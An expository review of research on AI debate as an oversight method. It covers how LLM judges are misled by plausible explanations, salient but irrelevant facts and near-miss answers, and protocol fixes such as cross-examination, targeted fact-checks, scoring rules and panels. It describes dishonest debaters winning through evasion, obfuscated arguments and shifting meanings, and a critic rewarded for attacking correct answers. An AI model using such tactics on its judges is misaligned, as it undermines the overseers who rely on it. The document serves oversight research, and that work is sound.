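A wrong answer may not need any special style to mislead a judge. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models whether a proposed answer to a question about an image was correct. The models could check the answer against the image. The researchers then repeated the test, adding to each answer an explanation arguing that it was correct.

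| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| The step-by-step reasoning behind the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| A deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

Plain explanations and persuasive arguments each cut the rejection rate for wrong answers by about 13 percentage points. The persuasive arguments used 41 different techniques, some of which produced much more rhetorical arguments than others, but a technique's effectiveness was unrelated to how rhetorical its arguments were.

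The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than two points. To separate the two effects, Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which describes a judge with two numbers. Discriminability, written d′, is how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. The decision criterion, c, is how convincing an answer has to be before the judge accepts it. They calculated both from the rejection rates:

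d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of correct answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(share of wrong answers rejected) + z(share of correct answers rejected)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Using the average rates in the table, a plain explanation lowers the criterion c from about −0.46 to −0.84 but raises discriminability d′ only from 0.54 to 0.61. Averaged across individual judges, the criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45 depending on the type of explanation, a clear shift towards acceptance, while discriminability showed no clear change.

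Explanations had this effect only when they fit the answer. Generic text made judges very slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from another question made them much stricter. With explanations, open models' rejection rate for wrong answers fell by about 20 points, but two of the six commercial models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers.

Knowing the answer only partly protected judges from persuasive arguments. On a set of easy questions, which judges answered correctly 93% of the time on their own, such arguments lowered the rate at which they rejected deliberately wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Instructing judges to be conservative, or to solve the question before judging, recovered some of the loss, but the amount varied greatly between models.

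There was no opponent in any of this, and the main finding may matter less in a debate than it first appears to. When a judge has to choose one of two answers and both come with equally good explanations, a lower bar helps both equally. In the standard signal detection model, the share of correct choices between two such answers depends only on discriminability:

share correct = Φ(d′ / √2),

where Φ is the reverse of z. With the values above, the judge would be right about 65% of the time without explanations and 67% with them, provided that the judge's impressions of the two answers vary independently.

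A protocol that lets the judge accept both answers has no such protection. A judge who lowers the bar for any well-explained answer would produce false acceptances like those in Elasky and Nakasako's programming debates, although the researchers didn't test for this effect.

Prominence given to only one answer wouldn't cancel out either. In a further test with 12 of the judges, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the proposed answer named. Judges rejected 73% of wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 57.5% when they saw an explanation alone, and 50.3% when they saw the explanation and the box. The box marked the object correctly but was no evidence that the object was the right answer. A debater who keeps pointing to the carboxylase and correctly describing what it does may get the same benefit.

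### When distractions add up

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studied salience in models that answer questions themselves. When asked whether to drive or walk to a car wash 50 metres away, models often recommend walking because the distance is short, and overlook that the car has to be there. The researchers wrote 1,145 questions like this, each with an impossible premise surrounded by prices, times or distances that invite a calculation. A response passed only if it identified the problem and declined to carry on as if the plan could work.

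The best of the 12 models passed 54.8% of the time, and eight passed less than 30% of the time. These rates don't estimate how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use, because the researchers selected questions that at least one of four strong models had already failed, and all four were among the 12 tested.

Passing became rarer as the number of irrelevant figures in a question rose. To describe this, Wu and colleagues offer a simple model of competing signals. A question starts with some evidence margin μ in favour of noticing the problem, and each distraction j subtracts a load λⱼ:

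probability of noticing = 1 / (1 + e^−(μ − λ₁ − λ₂ − … − λₘ)).

If μ is 1.5 and each distraction has a load of 0.3, the model detects the problem 82% of the time with no distractions and 43% of the time with six, the average number of figures in these questions. Each distraction multiplies the odds of detection by about 0.74.

This has the same form as the earlier log-odds model for a judge who leans the wrong way, except that the salience term grows with every distraction. If judges work like this, Bob does best by filling his 450 words with vivid facts about clotting, and Alice hurts her own case if she repeats them.

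The evidence for the formula is thin. The formula, which the researchers call stylised, assumes that a distraction can never help, and the decline follows from that assumption. They also compared different questions with more or fewer figures, instead of adding figures to the same question, so the questions with more figures may have been harder for some other reason.

Their most useful result for debate concerns responses that noticed the problem early and went along with the request anyway. One model, GLM-5.1, did this on 44% of the questions and refused on only 27%. When the researchers took such cases from four models and asked again with the problem stated openly, more than 90% of the responses passed. Asking about the problem without the surrounding task worked about as well. The models had the relevant knowledge but didn't act on it until the question drew attention to the problem.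 This is less surprising given that all of these responses had already mentioned the problem, and the test doesn't show what would happen with models that had missed it altogether.

### Telling a fact from its neighbour

A debater who covers all the right topics can seem to have given the right answer. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* gives an idea of how often a model judge makes this mistake, using checklist answers in which near-misses replace some of the correct facts. In an answer about refrigerators, for example, a claim that evaporation releases heat into the interior replaces the fact that the refrigerant absorbs heat as it evaporates.

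A judge who checked only whether a topic came up would wrongly credit about 65% of missing facts, because that is how often one of these replacements fills the gap. The experimenters didn't test such a judge, but they did test a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which credited 10.4%, so it was doing more than matching topics.

The 10.4% includes both gaps that contain a near-miss and gaps that contain nothing, and the published data don't distinguish them. Even if every mistake involved a near-miss, the model would have accepted only about 16% of the near-misses (10.4 divided by 0.65). The true figure could be far lower, because the model's one mistake on the refrigerator answer was to credit a fact when the answer had nothing in its place.

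Nearly all of the model's mistakes were accepting facts that were absent. It rejected only 0.1% of the facts that were present. Most of the judges in the image experiments also leaned towards acceptance. Five of the 130 checklist items accounted for 25 of the model's 85 errors. A debater who learned which items these were could exploit them repeatedly, whereas scattered mistakes would be of little use.

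This judge had a much easier job than a debate judge, because the checklist specified exactly which fact to look for and the correct facts appeared in the answers word for word. The experimenters acknowledge that this is closer to detecting sentences than to deciding what is true. Only 13 of the 15 questions were usable, because the judge's output was unreadable for every answer to the other two. The estimate would probably not hold for a judge who has to work out unaided which of 20 plausible sentences matters.

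### Can an opponent undo the effect?

In a debate without a checklist, the opponent can name the decisive difference instead. For example, Alice can tell the judge that the two sides differ only over which enzyme warfarin binds. This should help if salience works by drawing attention away from that difference. The results from the checklist and from the repeated car-wash questions both support this, since models did well once someone had told them what to check.

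In both cases, however, the judge or model could confirm the point immediately. The checklist judge had the answer in front of it, and a car obviously must be present to be washed. Neither case had an opponent, either. In a debate, Bob would agree that the enzyme is the issue and reply that the carboxylase is the enzyme that activates clotting factors. That is true, but it would bring the judge back to the easier question.

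In the necklace debate, one judge heard the decisive clue and set it aside, writing that the colonel's pockets "provided a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet." The judge had evidently learned of the indentations from the culprit's accuser or from the opening account, but preferred the clue that made a better story. Kenton and colleagues' strongest model judge made the same kind of mistake in some of the logic-puzzle debates.

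It seems best to treat naming the difference and proving it as separate tasks. Naming it stops the judge from counting shared facts as support for Bob, which may be enough when the judge has only lost track of the question. Naming the difference doesn't give the judge a reason to believe Alice about the enzyme. The epoxide measurement could, but only if the judge trusts her report of it.

An opponent also has to know what is influencing the judge, and the judge's own explanation may not reveal it. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better of two responses and give a reason. Each response was labeled with its date or its author. On explanatory questions, GPT-4o chose the first response 72% of the time when it was labeled 2025 and the other was labeled 1950, and 42% when the labels were swapped. That is a shift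 of 15 points, measured in the same way as the 8.6 points in the detective debates. The effect on Gemini was about half as large. Labeling a response as written by an expert also swayed GPT-4o.

A recent date or an expert author can be a fair reason to prefer an answer, so following the label isn't always a mistake. But the labels never appeared in either model's stated reasons, which were about clarity, fluency and completeness. If a judge's reasons for choosing the carboxylase are equally incomplete, Alice could answer every one of them without addressing what changed the judge's mind.

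## Protocol changes that focus the argument and let the judge check it

In the warfarin debate, Alice has to draw the judge's attention to the disputed enzyme and then give the judge a reason to believe her claim about it. Different rule changes might help with each task. Many of the rules for focusing an argument come from debates OpenAI ran between people in 2019. The researchers watched how dishonest experts won, then wrote rules to prevent it.

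### OpenAI's debates about physics puzzles

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates on questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require a good grasp of the concepts but little mathematics. One question is what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The level stays the same, because floating ice displaces its own weight in water. One debater honestly defended the correct answer, and the other defended a clearly worse one. The researchers wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They set the target this high because they thought honesty's advantage should be obvious without statistics.

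The first debates had few rules, and they didn't work reliably even when intelligent, motivated judges questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate. Dishonest debaters would ignore questions or pretend not to understand them. In a debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. The opponent asked what that meant and then asked a new question. Dishonest debaters also broke problems down misleadingly, so that each of their claims was true but together the claims led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking these arguments instead of presenting their own.

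Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* lists the rules the team had adopted by the end of 2020. The following rules matter most for close answers.

| Problem | Rule |
|---|---|
| The dishonest debater avoids questions and changes the subject | Each side states a few short claims, the other side objects, and the next round is about one disputed objection |
| Every claim is true, but together they mislead | The next round can be about whether the claims really favour the answer |
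| It is unclear whether a loosely worded claim counts as true | The judge decides which answer is better |
| A vague term changes its meaning when challenged | Debaters can cross-examine an earlier copy of their opponent |
| Debaters disagree about what the question means | Someone who has not seen the debate explains the wording |

Cross-examination addresses a problem that came up in another iceberg debate. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases and water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but that doesn't make the water spill. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the water spill, but there is no increase. Whichever step the honest debater challenges, the dishonest debater can switch to the meaning that makes it true.

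Under the new rule, the honest debater can question a copy of the opponent saved when the claim was made. The copy doesn't know which step will be attacked. If its answers are consistent, the honest debater attacks the step that fails under the meaning they give. If it contradicts itself, the honest debater shows the judge both answers. Language models are easy to copy, but people can't be copied, so the human debaters instead went back and replayed part of the debate when an answer surprised the other side.

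Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give no accuracy figures, so it's unclear how close the final rules came to the 90% target. They also worried that cross-examination could make training unstable, because a debater would need to be predictable to its own copies but unpredictable to its opponent, which is a copy of the same model. The rules didn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments, and Barnes and Christiano believed a dishonest debater could construct such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

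The choice of questions limits what these debates can show about the warfarin case. The researchers avoided questions that had a simple, decisive argument for the right answer and questions that debaters could answer only by citing observations. They had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos clearly showed what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily explain why. The last step of the warfarin debate depends on a laboratory measurement, and the researchers did not expect debate to handle steps of that kind.

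### The warfarin debate under these rules

The rules should still help Alice to reach that last step. Here is how such a debate might go.

1. Alice asks the person who explains the wording whether "How does warfarin reduce clotting?" asks for the enzyme that the drug acts on directly. The answer is yes, so Bob can't defend the carboxylase later by saying that warfarin blocks it indirectly.
2. Each debater makes two to four claims in up to 250 characters, or about 40 words. Bob claims that the carboxylase activates clotting factors, that these factors are under-activated in patients on warfarin, and that warfarin blocks the carboxylase. Alice claims that the carboxylase turns reduced vitamin K into epoxide, that another enzyme turns the epoxide back, and that warfarin blocks this second enzyme.
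3. Alice accepts Bob's first two claims and objects only to the third. Bob accepts her account of the cycle. The rules tell the judge to treat any claim that both sides accept as true, so neither debater needs to mention these facts again.
4. The next round is about whether warfarin acts on the carboxylase. Alice says that vitamin K epoxide builds up in people who take the drug, which is what one would expect if warfarin blocks recycling.
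5. Bob replies that his answer predicts a build-up too. Alice puts a question to the copy of Bob from step 2, which has not heard her argument. Would blocking the carboxylase produce more epoxide or less? If the copy says less, she quotes it against him. If it says more, it contradicts the cycle that Bob has accepted, and a judge can see this without any training in pharmacology.
6. Bob now has to deny the measurement. The last round is about one claim, that epoxide rises in people taking warfarin.

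Alice should make as few objections as possible. In the first version of the rules, Bob, as the dishonest debater, chose which disputed objection the next round would be about. If Alice had also objected to something he said about how the drug binds, he could have chosen that objection. The 250-character limit does her little harm here because the decisive difference can be stated briefly. It would be more of a problem if the judge had never heard of the vitamin K cycle.

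The rule about misleading implications would probably help most against an answer that is true but doesn't address the question. For example, when asked how warfarin works, Alice's opponent might say that it leaves clotting factors under-activated. Alice could then make the next round about whether this explains how the drug works.

An honest debater may also be less than certain about a measurement, and a simple contest punishes honesty about this. Barnes and Christiano give the example of a claim that has a 98% chance of being true. The honest debater says 98% and the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whichever number turns out closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. Their remedy is to score each debater with a rule under which stating one's actual probability gives the best average result. One such rule is

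score = log(probability given to what turned out to be the case).

The honest debater then averages −0.098 and the dishonest one −0.184, because the rare mistake costs the overconfident debater so much.

By step 6, the judge knows exactly what the debate depends on but still has to take Alice's word for it.

### Letting the debaters change their minds

Another way to spare the judge a hard decision is to have the debaters resolve their disagreement themselves. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaces competitive debate with a joint search for the answer. Two models first answer a question separately. If they disagree, each reads the other's argument and identifies the crux, the premise or step that the disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They repeat this until they agree or have had five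 turns. A weaker model then reads the discussion and gives the final answer.

The test used 620 cases in which two models disagreed and one of them was right. The questions came from GPQA and two broader sets of expert-level questions, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. Each wrong answer was a mistake that a capable model had made on its own, not one written to fit a role. Many may be near-misses, but the researchers did not grade how close they were.

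Across all conditions, the judges were right 62.1% of the time after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. On their own, they scored about 20%. The table averages the results for the two weaker judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

| Models and questions | Better model alone | Judge after debate | Judge after disagreement resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, GPQA | 60% | 57% | 67% |
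| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, SuperGPQA | 69% | 60% | 65% |
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Humanity's Last Exam | 64% | 40% | 38% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, GPQA | 65% | 58% | 76% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, SuperGPQA | 68% | 44% | 66% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, Humanity's Last Exam | 61% | 37% | 61% |

Debate's scores on Humanity's Last Exam are worrying because they are lower than the 50% a judge would get by guessing between the two answers. The wrong answers seem to have been more convincing than the right ones.

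The effect of disagreement resolution depended on how capable the judge was. For the pair GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, Jiang and colleagues added the stronger GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the three on each set of questions by how well they did without help. On average, the weakest judge scored 6.3 percentage points higher with disagreement resolution than with debate, while the two stronger ones scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn something from the conflict itself. However, they tested only one pair of models, and differences of three or four points could easily be noise with samples of 88 to 153 questions.

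The bigger concern is how little the judge does. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they agreed, GPT-4o-mini accepted their answer 605 times out of 607. Jiang and colleagues express the judge's accuracy roughly as

accuracy ≈ P(both models end up right) + q × P(they still disagree),

where q is the judge's chance of choosing correctly between two answers. If the models still disagree in 4% of cases, replacing a judge who guesses with a perfect one adds only two percentage points. For practical purposes, the models decide the answer.

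Two models that discuss a question can settle on the wrong answer even when one of them starts out right. On Humanity's Last Exam, Claude Sonnet 4 alone had the right answer in 64% of the disagreements, but after it discussed them with GPT-4o, the judge was right in only 38%. So about six times in ten, a discussion that began with one right answer and one wrong answer ended with the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call this an agreement trap.

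The models' stated confidence would not have helped the judge much in spotting wrong answers. The models rated their confidence as high, medium or low, which the researchers treated as a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of being right. The squared error of a "high" rating is about 0.06 when the model is right and 0.56 when it is wrong. The average squared errors were around 0.1 for right answers and 0.5 for wrong ones, so the models probably said "high" most of the time in both cases.

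Discussion did help with other questions. The researchers balanced the GPQA sample so that each model began with the right answer about half the time. Always trusting the same model would then give about 50% accuracy, but judges were right 66% to 77% of the time after disagreement resolution. The models must often have recognised the better argument. With the same balancing on Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 35% of the time.

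Looking for the crux seems useful for a near-miss, since two models that know the vitamin K cycle should quickly see that they differ only about the enzyme. Requiring them to agree seems dangerous. If the carboxylase answer appeals to models as it might to people, the model that began with the right enzyme could give it up, and the judge would then see two experts agree on the wrong one. Two models that share a misconception from the start would never disagree, and the experiment left out such cases. It also assumed that both models were honestly looking for the answer. It might be safer to have the models find the crux together and then argue opposite sides of it, so that the judge still hears the case for each enzyme.

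### When the judge can check a few facts

Once the debate has narrowed to a single claim, the protocol can let the judge look it up. One researcher tested a version of this in April 2026 and found that a little checking made judges worse.

The debates were about three invented worlds, so no model could know the answers in advance. A language model wrote a page-long description of each world and 106 questions, each with a correct answer and a plausible wrong one. A typical question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened one state's economy relative to its rival's. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a mid-sized open model, read the description and debated for three rounds. The judge did not see the description, but after the debate it could ask another copy of the model whether the text supported particular statements. That copy could answer "yes", "no" or "not addressed".

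| Checks allowed | Dishonest side wins, 70B judge | Dishonest side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | Not tested |

Each figure is based on 318 debates, except in the last row, which is based on 39. With two checks, the larger judge's mistakes rose from about 6 to about 30. They fell to zero with 20 checks, but this doesn't show that 20 checks are better than none, because a true mistake rate as high as 7% could still produce no mistakes in 39 debates.

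The researcher read the debates that the judges got right without checks and wrong with them, and found two main causes. One was that the checking model said "no" when the honest debater had said something true or nearly true, which caused about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes. In one case the judge asked whether the text said a penalty had been paid "without dispute". The text said it had been paid and didn't mention any dispute, so the reply should have been "not addressed".

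In about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, the judge checked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater. The checking model correctly confirmed the claim, and the judge took this as a reason to believe the debater's whole case. In the blockade question, for example, the debater arguing for a weakened economy could truthfully say that the rival still controlled the mountain passes, which would be true even if the blockade had made the first state stronger.

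Near-misses should make this second mistake more common, because so much of what the dishonest debater says is true. Suppose a debate contains ten claims, only one of which separates the answers, and the judge picks claims to check at random. The judge has a 20% chance of checking the decisive claim with two checks and a 50% chance with five, and can check everything with ten. A judge with only a few checks would use most of them on facts that fit both answers, which may partly explain why a few checks did more harm than none.

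However, checking had little room to help in this experiment, because the larger judge was already right 98% of the time without it. The wrong answers can't have been very hard to reject. A good check would help more if the judge started at even odds between the right answer and a close wrong one.

### Checking only the claims that separate the answers

A rule could keep the judge from wasting checks. Before each check, both debaters say what result they would expect if their answer were right, and the judge may run the check only if their predictions differ. The effects described here are inferred from the experiment and from the earlier model of a biased judge.

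Bob could not use this rule to have the under-activated clotting factors confirmed, because Alice would object that her answer predicts them too. He also could not have a checker confirm the medical shorthand that warfarin inhibits carboxylation, since both answers predict that. A check on epoxide would be allowed, because the two answers predict opposite changes in it.

Bob's best response is to match Alice's prediction by saying that his answer also leads to more epoxide, which leaves the judge no difference to check. The rule therefore needs something like cross-examination, so that Alice can ask a copy of Bob for the prediction before he knows why it matters. Without cross-examination, the next round could be about whether a blocked carboxylase would produce more epoxide, which a judge can work out from the cycle.

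The rule doesn't prevent misread checks, and it makes each one more harmful because so much depends on a single result. In the earlier model, a judge who half suspected Alice of making up the epoxide finding picked her answer 49% of the time once the salience term was included. If a checker who is wrong 5% of the time looks up the finding and confirms it, the judge's probability for her answer rises to 78%. With a checker who is wrong 20% of the time, it rises to about 62%. But if the more reliable checker misreads the source and says "no", the probability falls to 8%, and no other evidence in the debate is strong enough to reverse the drop.

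Asking about one thing at a time might prevent some misreadings like the one about the penalty, where the judge asked both whether someone had paid and whether anyone had objected. A question about epoxide should ask only whether it rises in people taking warfarin, not why. The checker could also quote the passage it relied on, and the debaters could reply before the verdict. In the experiment, the judge ran its checks after the debate had ended, so the honest debater could not point out a misreading.

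Claims about real science are also harder to check than claims about an invented world, where one page contains every relevant fact. Papers contradict each other, and a checker might find epoxide measurements taken in rats or at doses that no patient receives. A judge who gets no clear result might do better to abstain, if the protocol allowed it.

### One critique or a full exchange

These steps all lengthen a debate, and the extra turns may not be worth it. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, Elasky and colleagues found that judges gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time whether they saw the whole debate or only the opening statements, including the critic's first message. The researchers suggest using one answer, one independent critique and a verdict for scoring answers.

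Results from the two pairs where debate did not help are a small reason for caution. When the gpt-oss judge read only the opening statements, it checked the answer for itself in 16% of the reviewed correct verdicts, compared with 31% after a full debate. For the smallest Qwen judge, the share was 25%, compared with 53%. The later turns may have prompted these judges to check more for themselves, though their verdicts were no more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues likewise found that a third turn was useful in training only once they had weakened the judge.

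It probably also matters whether the critic can agree with an answer. Elasky and colleagues let their critics endorse answers, whereas Kenton, Janzer and colleagues rewarded theirs for every vote against the solution, even when the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. A critic trained that way has reason to attack right answers as well as wrong ones, so the other side needs a chance to reply. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, recommends borrowing rules from competitive debating. But Barnes and colleagues mention that American policy debate, a major form of competitive debating, has known imbalances between attack and defence, so such rules would need testing first.

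When the wrong answer is a near-miss, letting the proposer reply to the critic could help or hurt, depending on whether the proposer is right. If Alice proposes the recycling enzyme, a critic argues for the carboxylase, and Alice can't reply, the judge is left with the simpler and more appealing story. If Bob proposes the carboxylase and the critic brings up epoxide, a reply lets him turn the judge's attention back to clotting. Suppose that replies saved 10% of correct answers from rejection but let through another 20% of near-misses. They would raise accuracy only if more than two thirds of the proposed answers were correct, and even then training would reward the extra near-misses. Limiting the reply to the claim the critic disputed should reduce that harm, because Bob would then have to talk about epoxide.

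## Protocol changes to the verdict and the panel

At the end of the warfarin debate, the judge in most experiments has to choose Alice or Bob, so a judge who is 51% sure of Alice's answer gives the same verdict as one who is 95% sure. A forced choice loses more information when the wrong answer is close to the right one. Evidence shared by both answers shouldn't move the judge, so a careful judge who doubts Alice's report of the epoxide measurement will finish close to 50%. Experimenters can let the judge report that uncertainty, and they can also ask several judges instead of one.

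### Reporting a probability

The judge can state a probability for each answer, as judges in the New York experiment did. These probabilities can also be used to give debaters a more graded reward than a win or a loss. In debate research that Anthropic described in late 2023, a debater's main reward was the difference between the judge model's raw scores for the two answers, which equals the judge's log-odds. The winning debater gets about 2.94 if the judge is 95% sure and 0.04 if the judge is 51% sure. A reward based only on who won would be the same in both cases.

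A forced choice can also magnify a slight bias. Suppose every judge finishes the warfarin debate 55% sure of the carboxylase. If they must choose, Bob wins every time. Under the earlier training equation, with the same settings, a system that gives the near-miss 1% of the time would give it about 60% of the time after five updates. If the reward is the judge's probability instead, the same change takes about 50 updates. The system still ends up giving the wrong enzyme, but researchers have more time to notice.

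Judges need a reason to report what they actually believe. A proper scoring rule provides one, because a judge gets the best expected score by stating their true probability. One such rule charges a penalty of

penalty = (1 − probability given to the correct answer)².

If a judge thinks there is a 60% chance that Alice is right, reporting 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. Exaggerating to 95% raises it to about 0.36, and hedging to 50% raises it to 0.25.

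Calculating the penalty requires the correct answer, so experimenters can only train judges this way on questions that have an answer key. The mix of questions also matters. Suppose that judges are right 81% of the time on ordinary distractors and 45% on near-misses, as in the earlier model, and that a tenth of the questions are near-misses. A judge who can't tell the two kinds apart does best by reporting 77% confidence every time, which matches the judge's overall accuracy but is far too high for the near-misses. However, a judge can see how similar two answers are, so training on enough near-misses might teach it to be less confident when the answers are close.

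### Leaving a debate undecided

Anthropic also planned to let debates end undecided when neither side made a complete and convincing case. The aim was to reduce the harm from obfuscated arguments, since the judge would not have to pick a winner when neither case was clear. The experiments in the 2023 update did not test this, because the judge still had to choose one of two answers.

The earlier model of a biased judge gives an idea of the effect of allowing an undecided outcome. Suppose the judge decides only when at least 75% sure, and that the model's figures, with the salience term included, represent one judge's confidence in Alice's answer.

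| Alice's evidence | Judge's confidence in Alice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Five modest facts | 81% | Alice wins |
| One strong fact that the judge can check | 85% | Alice wins |
| One strong fact that the judge half suspects she made up | 49% | Undecided |
| One modest fact | 45% | Undecided |

In the last two rows, a forced choice would have rewarded Bob. Abstaining prevents that, but the system then learns nothing from these debates about which enzyme is right. The hardest questions get no labels, so the system will answer them from whatever it has learned elsewhere.

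Allowing an undecided verdict also helps only against weak biases. If the salience term were 2 instead of 0.6, a judge with one modest fact would be 83% sure of the carboxylase and would rule for Bob. Allowing the verdict also gives Bob a reason to confuse the judge when he is losing, because an undecided debate is better for him than a defeat.

Abstention can remove most of the labels. In data from Carro and colleagues, people who had read a debate were right 61.3% of the time. Keeping only the verdicts given with at least 85% confidence raised this to 75.0% but left just 27.6% of the verdicts. Out of 100 verdicts, about 61 right and 39 wrong become 21 right and 7 wrong, so the surplus of right verdicts over wrong ones falls from 22 to 14. If the mistakes are random, training probably works better on the full set, because random errors average out. Dropping the doubtful verdicts makes more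 sense if the mistakes are all biased in the same direction and the judges who make them are unsure.

Model judges may be confident even when they are wrong. Carro and colleagues instructed some models to hold a false general belief, and after the debate these models were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones, so a confidence threshold would have removed a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. Telling the models what to believe may have caused this, but a judge with a strong intuition about the carboxylase could behave in much the same way.

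### Rejecting both answers

Separate verdicts on each answer let a judge distinguish "I can't tell which is right" from "both are wrong", which a single undecided verdict doesn't. But when Elasky and Nakasako gave their judge this option, it still accepted 90% of the incorrect programs after a debate, so the option alone isn't enough.

It might help to ask the judge for three probabilities that add up to 100%: that Alice is right, that Bob is right, and that neither is. This suits questions where at most one answer can be correct, because the judge has no option to say both are right. If one debater said that warfarin blocks the carboxylase and the other said that it stops the gut from absorbing vitamin K, a knowledgeable judge might give 5% to each debater and 90% to neither. Experimenters could train the judge with the same kind of scoring rule as before.

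A stricter approach is to accept an answer only if it passes specific checks. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes this for a person reviewing a single model's answer. Whoever uses the method has to supply a limit on how often each check passes a false claim and another on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If three independent checks each pass a false claim at most 20% of the time, all three pass it at most 0.8% of the time, leaving aside mistakes by the person.

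As with looking up facts after a debate, this helps with a nearly correct answer only if the checks test the detail that makes it wrong. The 20% limit has to hold for Bob's claim that warfarin blocks the carboxylase.

### Debaters who may agree

Two answers can both be right as well as both wrong, but assigning the sides rules out both being right. In 2026, researchers who rebuilt Irving and colleagues' image experiment argued that debaters should be free to propose the same answer. Their main reason is that a rule requiring different answers would be hard to enforce on open-ended questions, because nobody has a dependable way to measure whether two such answers are really different.

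Near-misses strengthen their case. A similarity measure loose enough to recognise two wordings of one answer might also treat the recycling enzyme and the carboxylase as the same answer. Requiring disagreement could also produce near-misses. If Alice has already given the correct answer, Bob must find a different one that a judge might accept, and he can easily do that by changing one enzyme in hers.

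Agreement can remove the debaters' incentive to inform the judge. In the image experiment, two software debaters took turns revealing small squares of a picture until the judge had seen four of the 36. Each debater's reward depended on how much more the judge believed its answer than the other's. When both had to name an answer before revealing anything, they often named the same one. Their rewards were then zero whatever they revealed, so they had no reason to pick informative squares. On handwritten digits, the judge was right about 58% of the time, slightly worse than an earlier judge shown random squares.

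To solve this, the researchers let the second debater name an answer only after all the squares were visible, so the first debater had to show evidence that would hold up against any rival answer. Accuracy rose to between 81% and 88%, depending on the number of turns. The judge couldn't see which answers the debaters had named in these tests. When it could, the order in which they named their answers made little difference.

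They also argue that experimenters should train the judge, and on exactly the quantity the protocol has to produce. If the protocol has to pick the right answer from a list, the judge should learn to give a probability for every answer on the list. When they trained judges to say only whether the first debater's answer was correct, that debater's accuracy fell to about 10% for ten of the 13 judges, no better than guessing among ten digits, even though the judges' training scores kept improving. One likely explanation is that once most of the answers are wrong, a judge can score well by rejecting all of them, which gives the debater no reason to prefer a correct answer. The researchers don't know how to apply their advice to open-ended questions, which have no complete list of answers.

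Other evidence favours training the judge. Anthropic trained a judge alongside its debaters on questions about hidden stories, and the judge's accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge trained on the same questions without seeing the debates stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had probably learned something about evaluating arguments.

In the image experiment, however, debate lost its clear advantage over consultancy once the judges had trained on the protocol itself. The researchers first tested judges that had learned only from random squares. They varied how hard the debaters searched for persuasive evidence by making them pick at random from their best few moves instead of always taking the best one, a method known as quantilization. As a lone consultant searched harder, its answers became less accurate, by 3 to 23 percentage points depending on the images, while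 debaters' answers stayed about as accurate. After the judges trained on the protocol, no form of debate clearly beat consultancy. The researchers think the opponent had mainly kept the first debater away from rare combinations of squares that fooled judges without this training.

Restraining the debaters this way worked because random squares are fairly informative about a picture. But most facts about the vitamin K cycle fit both warfarin answers, so if Alice picks at random from her better arguments, she may never mention epoxide.

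### When a vote helps

A panel of judges can be more accurate than its individual members if most of them are more likely to be right than wrong. The figures in the table apply when the judges make independent mistakes and the majority decides.

| Number of judges | Each right 81% of the time | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 60% | 45% |
| 5 | 95% | 68% | 41% |
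| 15 | over 99% | 79% | 35% |

The 45% column is the earlier case of a judge who has one modest fact and slightly prefers the near-miss. If every judge shares that preference, a panel is less accurate than one judge, and a larger panel is less accurate still. This would not show in the overall results. If a tenth of the questions have near-misses and the rest have ordinary distractors, moving from one judge to five raises total accuracy from 77% to about 90%, while accuracy on the near-misses falls from 45% to 41%.

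Adding experts to the panel helps less than one might expect if every vote counts equally. Replacing two of the five judges with pharmacology students who are right 80% of the time raises the panel's accuracy from 41% to 67%, which is still lower than the accuracy of one student alone.

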